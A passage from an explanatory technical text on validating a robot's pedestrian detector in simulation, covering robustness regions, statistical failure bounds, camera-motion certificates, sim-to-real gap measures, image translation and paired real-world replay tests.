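where $u$ is the list of scene parameters, $S_z$ the 3D shape of an object of class $z$, $R$ the renderer and $C_z$ the classifier's score for that class. For the robot, $u$ would be fog density and sun elevation, $S_z$ the woman and $f$ the "pedestrian" score. The box consists of all settings with $a \le u \le b$, where $a$ lists the lowest value of each parameter and $b$ the highest. It must contain the starting setting $u_0$ and meet two conditions,

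$$\mathbb{E}[f(u)] \ge 1 - \epsilon_m \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Var}[f(u)] \le \epsilon_v,$$

so the average score over the box has to be high and the scores must not vary much. The tester picks the two small tolerances.

The simplest of their three ways to grow the box, written for one parameter, minimises

$$L(a,b) = -\int_a^b f(u)\,du + \frac{\lambda}{2}(b-a)^2.$$

The first term rewards a wide box with high scores. The second penalises width, which keeps the box from growing without limit. At each step the upper edge moves by an amount proportional to $f(b) - \lambda(b-a)$, so it moves outwards while the score at the edge exceeds the penalty and stops when the two are equal. Even with a score of 1 everywhere, the box would stop growing at a width of $1/\lambda$, which probably helps to explain why this version usually found smaller boxes than the other two. The other versions compare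 the box with a thin border just outside it and favour high scores inside and low scores in the border. One of them also uses the slope of the score at the edges.

With several parameters, Hamdi and Ghanem approximate the integral from the scores at the corners of the box. In the simplest version, eight parameters would require 256 evaluations per step, or about 205,000 over the 800 steps they used, a tiny fraction of the full grid. But the number of corners doubles with each added parameter and passes a billion with 30. Their experiments varied at most two parameters, the camera's elevation and its azimuth (its direction around the object).

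The Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio (SRVR), used to compare classifiers, is the average volume of the boxes divided by the volume of the whole space.

| Classifier | SRVR | Error rate on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

InceptionV3 made the fewest errors on photographs but had the smallest boxes of scene settings over which its output held. More generally, accuracy on a test set doesn't seem to determine how far a classifier's answers hold as the view changes.

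The exact ranking is less reliable. Hamdi and Ghanem kept an object only if its average score from a ResNet classifier reached 0.1, which may have favoured ResNet50. They also averaged over three methods of growing boxes, which often found different boxes, and started from only four points. They treat the ratio as a way to compare networks, since its value depends on the space and shapes the tester chooses.

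### Failures inside a confident region

Some of the maps contained small areas of failure surrounded by high scores, which Hamdi and Ghanem call semantic traps. InceptionV3, which gave very confident scores, had the clearest traps, especially for complicated shapes such as chairs. When they averaged the maps of ten cups over several networks, areas of failure remained in the same places. They suspect that the ImageNet training photographs include few cups from those angles.

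A box of settings can easily meet a condition on the mean score and still contain settings where the detector fails. Suppose the robot's detector scores 0.85 almost everywhere in a box but 0.10 in a pocket that makes up 1% of it. The mean is 0.84 and the variance is 0.0056. A tester who requires a mean of at least 0.80 and a variance of at most 0.01 will accept the box, although the robot drives on towards the woman at every setting in the pocket. With these scores, the variance condition rejects the box only when the pocket reaches about 2% of it. A safety claim should require a score of at least 0.5 at every setting.

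The growing procedure can miss traps inside the box because it evaluates only the corners, which move outwards as the box grows, and leaves most of the interior untested. The corner approximation is accurate when the score changes slowly, but the score changes abruptly at the edge of a trap. The published algorithm also returns its box after the last step without checking the mean and variance. A tester should therefore treat the box as provisional and test inside it.

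Ruiz and colleagues map the failures instead. Once their search has found a failing setting, they lay a grid around it and test its nearest neighbours, two for each parameter. They repeat this for every neighbour that fails, until only passing settings surround the region. The number of tests depends on the size of the failing region rather than the size of the whole space. The method can't reach a separate failing region, so it needs a new starting failure for each one.

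They suspect that failures in a simulator usually form connected regions like this, rather than isolated points. If so, testers who found one failure could find more by searching nearby, and a random sample would be likely to hit a large region. But the direct evidence is limited. When they varied one parameter of face shape and one of texture, only one of the networks they mapped had a failing region.

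### Testing the box with fresh draws

The robot's developers plot their 1,000 settings. The 100 in which the detector loses the woman all have thick fog or a low sun. None of them falls in the box the owner asked about, where fog density ranges from 0 to 40 and sun elevation from 15° to 60°. Suppose 640 of the passes fall in that box. The developers then draw 300 new settings inside it, in the same mix as before, and the detector finds the woman in all 300.

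If a share $p$ of the settings in the box failed, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the detector fails in at most about 1% of the box. If n draws produce no failures, the 95% confidence bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a failure.

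If the developers chose the box after seeing where the losses fell, the 640 passes already inside it should not be counted, because the lack of losses there is partly a result of that choice. For example, a detector might fail at random in 10% of settings, regardless of fog. If 1,000 of its results are listed in order of fog density, the longest unbroken run of passes will average nearly 50 settings. A tester who draws an interval around that run and applies the formula will get an upper bound of about 6%, although the true failure rate there is still 10%. With two parameters, there are many more boxes to choose from, and the error can be larger. A box produced by region growing also needs fresh draws, because the procedure used the scores to place its edges.

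If one of the 300 draws had failed, the bound would have risen to about 1.6%. Shrinking the box to exclude the failure would again fit the box to the data, so the developers would need another 300 draws. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a box will pass by chance. A box with a failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 draws without a failure, so a team that tries ten such boxes has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The test report should therefore include the boxes that failed. If the developers retrain the detector on the 300 images, those images can no longer serve as evidence of its failure rate.

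If all settings in the box were equally likely, the remaining 1% could be a single patch, spanning 4 units of fog and 4.5° of sun elevation, in which the detector always fails. Weather changes slowly, so a robot operating in those conditions could miss every pedestrian for a quarter of an hour. This is a reason to run a search inside the box as well, even after 300 draws without a failure.

### Certificates for camera movement

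A proof could cover every setting in a region and leave no 1% over. Researchers have got furthest with camera movement, where geometry determines how the image changes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, start by changing the classifier. Instead of running it on one image, they average its class scores over many images from camera positions scattered at random around the true one. If the camera moves a little, the new cloud of positions mostly overlaps the old one, so the average can't change much. For movement $\alpha$ along a single axis, they prove that the answer stays the same if

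$$|\alpha| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the random positions, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning class's average score, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a spread of 10 cm and bounds of 0.9 and 0.1, the winning class is guaranteed not to change for movements of up to 12.8 cm.

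Hu and colleagues tested this on 20 household objects in a simulated room. On 81.7% of the test images, the smoothed classifier was right and the certificate covered every movement of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It requires a dense 3D point cloud of the entire room, and the theorem assumes that any rotation is about a fixed axis. Because the method estimates the average scores from 1,000 sampled images, each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

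The smoothed classifier was also tested on a real camera, mounted on a robot arm looking at six objects. The arm moved the camera by up to 1.25 cm or 2.5°, and a pose counted as robust if the classifier was right at all ten positions tested. For each direction of movement, smoothing helped on at most four of the 114 poses, and for one direction it helped on none. This is mild evidence that smoothing works outside the simulator. The test left out certification, so it provides no evidence about the certificates.

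Later work has made such certificates stricter or reduced the computation they need. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reports about 80% certified accuracy using only 30% of the projected images, and extends the method to a point cloud from a single frame. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* proposes a deterministic proof because a probabilistic certificate can be wrong, which may be unacceptable where safety is at stake.

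Deterministic proofs have so far covered much smaller movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark built on the same simulated room, with example movements of 0.01 mm and 0.00025°. The benchmark uses networks with four or six layers and images of 32 by 56 pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) keeps the same networks and image size.

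Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, handle larger movements by considering only flat objects such as road signs and runways. A formula called a homography turns one view of a flat surface into another, so they need no point cloud. They calculate upper and lower limits on each pixel's brightness over the whole range of movement. A cap on how fast the brightness can change ensures that these limits also hold between the sampled angles, which an ordinary grid doesn't cover. A verification program then checks whether the network gives the same answer for every image within the limits.

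They could certify 76% of handwritten digits for sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. For a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images under shifts of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of 1°. The classifier may still be correct on the other images, because limits on separate pixels also allow combinations that no camera position would produce, and the proof has to cover those too. The method assumes that any lens distortion has been corrected and that nothing moves in front of the flat object as the viewpoint changes.

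None of this would certify the robot's detector over its range of fog and sun settings. The closest application would be to camera tilt as the robot climbs a kerb, but the woman is not flat, and the published results are for classifiers, not detectors.

### Which images and settings the result covers

The 300 clean draws bound the failure rate for one mix of settings. If a foggy November makes some settings in the box up to ten times as likely as they were in the mix, the bound of 1% rises to 10%. A deterministic certificate does not depend on this mix within its range of movement, but the share of images that receive one still depends on which images the tester chose. The box also leaves out everything the developers held fixed. All 1,300 settings showed the same woman, 12 metres away on a dry pavement, so the bound does not extend to a child or a wet street.

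The main limit of these results is that they all concern images from the simulator, and a more realistic scene doesn't remove it. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) calculate bounds on the colour of each pixel for a whole range of camera positions in a Gaussian splat scene, the kind of reconstruction from photographs described earlier. Their software handles scenes with more than 750,000 splats. The bounds are rigorous for what the reconstruction would show, but they don't establish that the real street would look the same. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls the soundness of such reconstructions an open question, and its method follows the proof with a statistical check in the new environment.

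Ruiz and colleagues offer some evidence that a simulated map can reflect the network and not just the renderer. They trained one network on real photographs without faces turned far to one side, and another without faces turned far to the other. Compared with a network trained on the full range of poses, each did worst on simulated faces turned to the side missing from its training, so the simulated test revealed a gap in the real training data. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on real photographs of turned faces, and the gap was much larger than the small regions of failure that a safety test has to find.

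They also quote a general inequality from research on learning across different kinds of data,

$$\epsilon_{\text{real}} \le \epsilon_{\text{sim}} + d + \ell,$$

in which $\epsilon_{\text{real}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ are a yes-or-no classifier's error rates on real and simulated images, $d$ measures the distance between the two distributions of images, and $\ell$ measures how far their correct labels disagree. Sampling and certification can make $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ as small as the tester likes to demand, but they leave $d$ untouched. If some program could tell every rendered image from every photograph, $d$ would be at its maximum, and the inequality would allow any real error rate at all.

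## Measuring how simulated images differ from real ones

The distance $d$ in that inequality also includes differences that don't affect the robot's detector, such as an odd pixel in the same corner of every rendered image. The developers need to know which differences change the score, and whether those differences change it by the same amount in fog as in clear air.

### Where the differences come from

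Sunlight bounces off walls and pavement, passes through the air and a lens, and lands on a sensor. The camera's software then turns the sensor's readings into an image. A simulator can get any of these steps wrong, and it can also put the wrong things in the scene.

| Source | Typical error in a simulator | How it can affect the robot's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and reflections | Cloth, skin and wet ground reflect light too evenly | The woman's coat lacks texture that the network learned from photographs |
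| Light transport | The renderer leaves out light that bounces between surfaces | Shadows are too dark or too sharp, which changes her outline |
| Lens | A perfect pinhole replaces the real lens | People near the edge of the image have the wrong shape |
| Sensor noise | Every pixel is clean | Faint outlines remain visible in fog where noise would hide them |
| In-camera processing | Automatic exposure and white balance are missing | Colour and brightness are wrong across the whole image |
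| Weather model | Fog is perfectly even, and no water collects on the lens | The score falls too slowly or too quickly as the weather worsens |
| Clutter and variety | The street is tidy, and the same few pedestrians recur | There is less to mistake for a person, and there are fewer unusual people to miss |

*Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) tested many of these components by changing one at a time. The main experiment used small red and green cones on a laboratory floor and a hand-built virtual copy of the room. Replacing the calibrated lens model with a pinhole was the most harmful change for a detector trained on photographs, probably because it altered the cones' shapes. Removing reflections from the floor, tracing one ray of light per pixel instead of four, and adding noise made little difference. A single virtual lamp gave slightly more realistic results than 20 lamps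 arranged to imitate the real lighting, so a more faithful component does not always bring the detector's response closer to reality.

The researchers also compared frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V with street photographs, using a network that labels every pixel. Matching the frames' white balance to that of the photographs brought the network's performance closer to its performance on real images. They conclude that large-scale colour and shape matter more than fine detail, and that modelling noise may not be worth the effort for tasks like these, but they warn that other tasks may be sensitive to other effects. This advice is useful for clear scenes, but not for thick fog, where noise can determine whether the woman is visible at all.

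### Distances between sets of images

The best-known measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A tester passes all the images through Inception, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and records the values in one of its last layers. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those values summarise each set, and the distance between the real set $r$ and the simulated set $s$ is

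$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. FID needs neither labels nor matching pairs, which makes it easy to compute. But it gives one number for a whole set, so unrealistic fog in 5% of the images will hardly affect it. It also mixes appearance with content, so even real photographs of two different streets will have an FID above zero. And it compares features from the Inception network, while the robot's detector may depend on different ones.

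*SymDrive* (2025) compares eight sets of results for redrawing a recorded street from a camera moved 3 metres sideways. It reports FID and a detection measure, NTA-IoU, which checks whether a detector finds the vehicles where they should be. The same four methods score best on both measures, so FID does separate good renderings from bad ones, but it is less reliable for closer comparisons. The method with the best FID, 72.0, scored 0.572 on detection, while another with a worse FID of 84.1 scored 0.578. Lower in the ranking, a method with an FID of 113 did worse on detection than one with a worse FID of 131.

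Other measures compare a single rendering with a photograph of the same scene. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, lists the structural similarity index (SSIM) and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compare properties such as brightness and contrast. These scores can fall sharply when a rendering is two pixels out of line, which would rarely matter to a detector. They can also barely change when a distant pedestrian is missing, because a figure 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers only about 0.1% of a 1280 by 720 pixel image and has little effect on the average.

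### Performance on matched sets

A more direct approach is to run the detector on both sets of images and compare how well it does. For a fair comparison, the sets must have similar content. If the simulated pedestrians stand closer to the camera than the real ones, the detector will find them more easily, even if they look unrealistic.

In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) matched content object by object. They also used cones, each 3.8 cm in size. They cut out a patch of 120 by 120 pixels around each cone, then searched the real and simulated patches for ones in which the labelled cones filled nearly the same area, with an overlap of at least 0.8. This gave them a real batch and a simulated batch with similar content. For each batch, they recorded the IoU between the detector's boxes and the true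 boxes. They compared the batches using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the IoU values would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. The detectors' average IoU was about 0.8, so a distance of 0.08 would be about a tenth of that average.

The method also reports the share of patches in one set that have a counterpart in the other. When the researchers compared images of the real laboratory with those of a simulated hallway, this share fell below 20% for green cones. A small distance would then be weak evidence that the two sets are similar, because it would cover only a small part of the data.

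To estimate how much images differ without a sim-to-real gap, the researchers split the laboratory images into groups of 100, with about 1,400 cones per group, and compared real groups with real ones and simulated groups with simulated ones. About 60% of patches had a counterpart in these comparisons, against about 50% between real and simulated groups. The performance of a detector trained on photographs was almost as similar between real and simulated images as within either kind, but a detector trained on simulated images showed a large gap on the same data. The gap therefore depends on both the simulator and the detector, so a figure measured with one detector may not hold for another.

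Comparing distributions can hide differences between simulated and real results in individual settings. Suppose a batch contains photographs of ten real cones and a simulated copy of each. The detector finds the first five cones in simulation and the other five in the photographs. The two distributions could be identical, giving a distance of zero, even though the detector's results differ for every cone. This doesn't matter if the tester wants an average detection rate, but it does matter to the robot's owner, who wants to know which settings are safe.

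### Differences on paired images

In *Instance Performance Difference*, Chen and Negrut (2024) paired each object in a photograph with its synthetic copy and compared a detector's performance on the two. They used this comparison to choose the most realistic of several methods for producing images of lunar rocks.

Precisely matched pairs of real and simulated images are hard to make. Elmquist and colleagues tracked their camera and cones with a motion-capture system, but the renderings still didn't line up exactly with the photographs. They then made simulated sets that differed only by small errors in the camera's pose, with standard deviations of 1° and 1 cm. Comparing these sets pair by pair gave larger differences than comparing their distributions. Part of any gap measured on pairs may therefore come from imperfect alignment, and comparing simulated sets in this way gives a rough estimate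 of how much.

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compared object detection on matching real and simulated images from two public datasets. KITTI contains video recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, and Virtual KITTI 2 recreates five of its sequences frame by frame in a game engine. They ran a small and a large version of the YOLOv8 detector on both and computed average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 1 for finding and correctly naming vehicles.

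| Scene | Small model, real | Small model, simulated | Large model, real | Large model, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Urban road and busy intersection | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Busy intersection, camera mostly still | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The easiest and hardest scenes in simulation were also the easiest and hardest in reality, but the size and even the direction of the gap varied from scene to scene. Statistical significance is a poor guide to which gaps matter. On the urban road, the large model averaged 0.50 on both the real and simulated versions, yet a paired test found a significant difference ($p = 0.014$), while an unpaired test found none ($p = 0.484$). Pairing removes the variation between frames, so a paired test can detect a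 consistent difference of less than 0.01, which would hardly matter in practice. A non-significant result doesn't establish agreement either. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated frames would. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable and then report the measured gap with its uncertainty.

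Some of the difference came from the labels and from missing cars rather than from how the images looked. In the crowded urban scene, the simulator labelled 5,327 vehicles, but people had labelled only 2,898 in the photographs, partly because they tended to skip cars that were mostly hidden. Some of the large model's "false positives" on the photographs were real cars that nobody had labelled. On the forest road, both versions had 1,413 labels, but the model produced 2,503 vehicle detections on the photographs and 1,591 on the renderings. Many of the real cars were missing from the virtual copy; one simulated frame contained three cars where the photograph showed at least five.

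The robot's developers can avoid the labelling problem by comparing the score for one known person in a photograph with her score in a rendering of the same scene. They would still need to render the clutter around her, since a bin or a parked bicycle could affect her score.

### Constant gaps and growing gaps

Let $s_{\text{sim}}(u)$ and $s_{\text{real}}(u)$ be the detector's scores for the same person at setting $u$, first in the rendering and then in the photograph. The gap at that setting is

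$$g(u) = s_{\text{real}}(u) - s_{\text{sim}}(u).$$

Let $u_0$ be the setting in clear air. Each real score is the simulated score plus the gap, so subtracting the real score at $u_0$ from the one at $u$ gives

$$s_{\text{real}}(u) - s_{\text{real}}(u_0) = \big[s_{\text{sim}}(u) - s_{\text{sim}}(u_0)\big] + \big[g(u) - g(u_0)\big].$$

The real change equals the simulated change plus the change in the gap. If the gap is the same at both settings, it cancels, and the simulator predicts the effect of fog exactly, even though all its scores are wrong. The earlier bound of $\tau + 2\delta$ is the worst case, where the gap is $+\delta$ at one setting and $-\delta$ at the other.

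Suppose the developers simulate a second pedestrian, who scores 0.92 in clear air and 0.61 in fog. The table shows how she might score on real photographs. (All values are illustrative.)

| Gap in clear air | Gap in fog | Real score in clear air | Real score in fog | Real change | Detected in real fog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.84 | 0.53 | −0.31 | Yes |
| −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.49 | −0.31 | No |
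| −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.38 | No |

With a constant gap of −0.08, the simulator predicts the change correctly and the model still detects the pedestrian in fog. With a constant gap of −0.12, the predicted change is also correct, but the real score in fog falls below the threshold of 0.5. In the last row, the gap nearly doubles as the fog thickens, so the simulator underestimates the effect of the fog and the robot drives on towards the pedestrian. Comparing photographs and renderings only in clear air would give the same gap of −0.08 in the first and last rows.

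A claim about sensitivity, such as "fog lowers the score by at most 0.35", therefore depends on how much the gap between simulated and real scores changes when fog is added. But the claim that the robot will brake depends on the gap in fog itself. If the simulated score is 0.61, the real score can be at most 0.11 lower for that claim to hold.

The gap between a detector's scores on renderings and on photographs can be expected to grow as images get harder. Many detectors first compute an unbounded number and then convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with a logistic function, which is nearly flat where the score is close to 1 and steepest where it is 0.5. Suppose that switching from renderings to photographs always lowers the unbounded number by 0.6. A score of 0.92 in clear air then falls by 0.06 to 0.86, while a score of 0.61 in fog falls by 0.15 to 0.46. A small gap on easy images is therefore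 weak evidence of a small gap near the threshold.

The gap also varies between photographs taken at the same setting. If the gap in fog were normally distributed with a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about 27% of the photographs would score below 0.5, even though the average score of 0.53 is a pass.

### A gap that changed at night

Fokkinga and colleagues also built a dataset that shows this with real images. They took four videos of an intersection in Eindhoven from the same camera position, labelled 60 frames from each, and simulated 1,000 frames for each of the four conditions. They placed the simulated vehicles at random along the lanes, so the real and simulated sets match in conditions but not frame by frame. The table gives the AP for each condition and the gap, calculated as real minus simulated.

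| Condition | Small model, real | Simulated | Gap | Large model, real | Simulated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.67 | 0.55 | +0.12 | 0.79 | 0.73 | +0.06 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | +0.11 | 0.79 | 0.72 | +0.07 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.36 | +0.28 | 0.76 | 0.56 | +0.20 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 | +0.15 | 0.61 | 0.59 | +0.02 |

In daylight, rain had almost no effect in either simulation or reality, so the gap between them hardly changed. At night, rain lowered the small model's real AP by 0.11 but raised its simulated AP by 0.02. The large model's real AP fell by 0.15, while its simulated AP rose by 0.03. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the effect of darkness, which lowered the small model's AP by 0.19 in simulation and 0.03 in reality.

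A tester who compared only dry daylight with a rainy night would have missed this. Between those two conditions, the small model lost 0.14 in reality and 0.17 in simulation, but these figures are close only because two large errors nearly cancel.

AP was lower in simulation than on real images in every row, so a test that required a minimum AP would tend to produce false alarms. Even with these lower scores, a test of robustness could still have missed a failure. If the rule had been that rain at night may lower AP by at most 0.05, both models would have passed in simulation and failed on the real images.

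These figures come from one intersection, with a single 15-minute video for each real condition, so differences in traffic may explain some of the changes. The team simulated rain mainly by changing how the ground reflected light, which may be why it had so little effect on the detectors. The models also often missed simulated trucks or classified them as cars. Counting only cars brought the results closer together, though most of the differences remained significant.

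Fokkinga and colleagues looked for a check that would work without labelled photographs. They plotted each detection's confidence against its height in the image, which indicates the vehicle's distance from the camera. For the large model in daylight, a fitted curve explained 27% of the variation in confidence on real images and 4% on simulated ones. This shows that the two sets differ, but not whether AP would be similar on both. They conclude that nobody has yet found a way to validate such a simulation without real data.

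### What driving studies measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of automated driving and counted what they compared. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, 96 driving behaviour, 37 vehicle dynamics and 34 safety outcomes such as collisions, while 23 reported no metric. Within the perception group, 30 studies used detection accuracy, 27 average precision and 18 FID or a closely related metric. Only eight of the 235 studies reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

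According to the review, reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict. Better images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, and a small timing error can reverse the verdict of a test near a braking threshold. To connect an image measure to a verdict, researchers have to show that the discrepancy changes the system's behaviour and that this change alters the verdict. Only 61 studies use more than one of the four families of measures, and three use all four. These studies do not necessarily trace a discrepancy through to a verdict, and the reviewers could not establish how many do.

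Most of the effort goes into reducing the gap, which 179 of the studies attempt. Of the 103 that propose a remedy without measuring the gap, 15 do not substantively evaluate whether the remedy works.

### Making the images more realistic

Image translation redraws each rendering to look like a photograph, often with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024) describes how CycleGAN, a widely used version, is trained to preserve the content. It translates a simulated image into a realistic one and back again, and is penalised for any difference between the original and the image that comes back. The penalty doesn't apply directly to the translated image, which is the one the detector receives.

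*Evaluating a GAN for enhancing camera simulation for robotics* (2022) lists the dangers of enhancing simulated images with a GAN as artefacts, inconsistency between frames, and changes to the ground truth, including phantom objects. A phantom pedestrian would make the simulator's labels wrong and undermine the robot's check on the empty pavement. The paper evaluates a translation network called EPE-GAN, which the camera-component study used as a benchmark. In that study, EPE-GAN did more than any change to the lens, lighting, colour or noise to bring the performance of detectors and segmentation networks trained on photographs closer to their performance on real images. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022) reports that a lane-keeping system in CARLA drove more as it did in reality when its camera images were translated.

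This is good evidence that translation can reduce the gap in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that the gap stays the same as conditions worsen. Suppose a translation network trained mainly on clear-weather photographs reduces the robot's gap in clear air from −0.08 to −0.02 and leaves the gap in fog at −0.15. The images are more realistic on average, but the simulator now underestimates the effect of fog by 0.13 instead of 0.07. A network trained this way might also thin the fog, because its training rewards images that look like streets in clear weather.

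Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also need testing in bad conditions. *NeuralSRender* (2026) uses one to turn CARLA renderings into realistic video. On real photographs, a detector trained on the original renderings reached an AP of 35.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100, counting boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5), and one trained on the generated video reached 40.6. The benefit depended on the task. When the diffusion model received only depth information from the simulator, the detector's AP fell to 30.9, but a segmentation network trained on the same video improved.

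These figures also concern training data, and images that are better for training are not always better for testing. In the camera-component study, matching the colour and brightness of the game frames to real photographs made them slightly more realistic for testing a network trained on photographs. When the researchers trained a network on the adjusted frames instead, its performance on its own data predicted its performance on real streets less well. The gain in NeuralSRender therefore does not show whether a finished detector would score the generated pedestrians as it scores real ones.

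Neural rendering starts from recordings of a real place, so it reproduces much of the clutter and texture. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns a recorded drive into a CARLA scenario and renders the camera's view with Gaussian splatting. Compared with CARLA's own renderings, these views looked more like the recordings, and a driving model that used them behaved more as it had in the real reference runs. The study connects image quality to behaviour, as Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend, but it covers only one urban scenario. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cautions that generative and neural methods still produce artefacts and invented content, and do not correct errors in how the simulated vehicle moves.

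The change in the gap is especially hard to measure for new viewpoints. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a driving model trained on real images on synthetic views from the recorded camera positions and from shifted ones. The model's perception score changed little at the shifted positions, but its planning score fell more. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations rather than to flaws in the rendering. They may well be right, but the original drive has photographs only from the recorded positions, so nobody can calculate $g(u)$ at the shifted ones.

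The robot's developers can choose where to take their photographs. To find out whether translation makes their fog test more accurate, they need real images from both clear air and fog that were not used to train the translation network. They can then calculate the gap at each setting with and without translation. The improvement that matters for the robot is a smaller gap in fog, where the detector's score is closest to 0.5.

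## Repeating simulated tests in the real world

Comparing scores on photographs and renderings shows the developers how large the gap is at the settings they photographed. The detector passed 900 of its 1,000 simulated tests, but the robot's owner wants to know how many of those 900 it would also pass on a real pavement. To estimate this, the developers can use paired replay, which means repeating some of the simulated tests in the real world, under conditions as close to the simulated ones as they can manage, and comparing the two results test by test.

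### Choosing, matching and repeating the tests

The sample has to include simulated passes as well as failures, because only repeating passes in the real world can reveal failures that the simulation missed. The developers have to choose the passes at random. If they picked them by hand, they might well choose thin fog and a high sun, where the detector passes most easily. They draw 50 of the 900 passes and 50 of the 100 failures, shuffle the order, and don't tell the people running the outdoor tests which cases passed in simulation.

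Each outdoor test needs an adult standing 12 metres from the robot on a dry pavement, with the right sun and the right fog. The sun's elevation follows from the place, date and time. For the fog, the developers need a visibility meter, which gives the distance $V$ at which contrast falls to 5%. That means $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$, or $\beta \approx 3/V$. Each unit of the simulator's fog density adds 0.003 per metre to $\beta$, so

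$$\text{fog density} \approx \frac{1000}{V},$$

with $V$ in metres. A visibility of 25 metres corresponds to a density of 40.

Real fog won't measure exactly 40. If the reading is slightly off, the developers can rerun the simulation at that value and compare the outdoor result with the rerun. If it is far off, they are testing a different setting and should wait for another morning.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* used reruns of this kind to check a simulator against a real car on a test track. The study put the conditions actually achieved on the track back into the simulator and ran each test five times. On a measure that averages the difference between two trajectories over the whole drive, the five simulations differed from each other by 0.17 to 0.37 and from the real drive by 0.90 to 1.39. The variation between identical simulations was therefore too small to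 explain the difference from reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues also distinguish this variation, which they call flakiness, from the reality gap, although it makes the gap harder to measure.

Flakiness can be severe. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) lists 13 simulated attempts by a robot to put a can in a basket, each replayed with the same seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Nine of the 13 replays ended with the opposite result. The listed seeds are not consecutive, so this rate may not be typical. Still, anyone comparing a single simulated run with a single real one should first check that the simulated run gives the same result when repeated.

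Real results vary too. In the earlier example where the second pedestrian's average score in real fog was 0.53, about 27% of photographs scored below 0.5, which counts as a miss. Suppose the developers take three photographs at that setting, and misses are independent. The test fails 61% of the time if one miss is enough to fail it, 18% if the majority decides, and 2% if one detection is enough to pass. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used the most lenient of these rules for small robots that had to cross obstacles, passing a robot if it reached the goal in one of up to three tries. The developers in the pedestrian example should choose their rule before going outside. They decide that the first photograph counts as the result, and use the other two to see how much the score varies.

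People can also be too quick to conclude from repeated trials that simulation and reality agree. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares 20 simulated and 20 real trials for each test condition. It calls a condition consistent with reality if the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages includes zero. With pass/fail results, 10 successes in simulation and 14 in reality would qualify, because the interval for that 20-point difference runs from about −10 to +50 points. Meeting this criterion shows only that the trials did not detect a difference, and 20 trials a side can easily miss one. A more useful idea in the same study is to check whether the simulated and real trials stop at the same stage of the task, because failures that appear to match can have different causes.

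### Weighting the results back to the full test set

The developers' replays fill a table with four cells. (All numbers are illustrative.)

| | Passed outdoors | Failed outdoors | Each replay stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed in simulation** | 45 | 5 (missed failures) | 900/50 = 18 tests |
| **Failed in simulation** | 10 (false alarms) | 40 | 100/50 = 2 tests |

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false omission rate is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, here 5 of 50, or 10%. The owner should look at the false omission rate first, because the decision to let the robot drive relies on the simulated passes.

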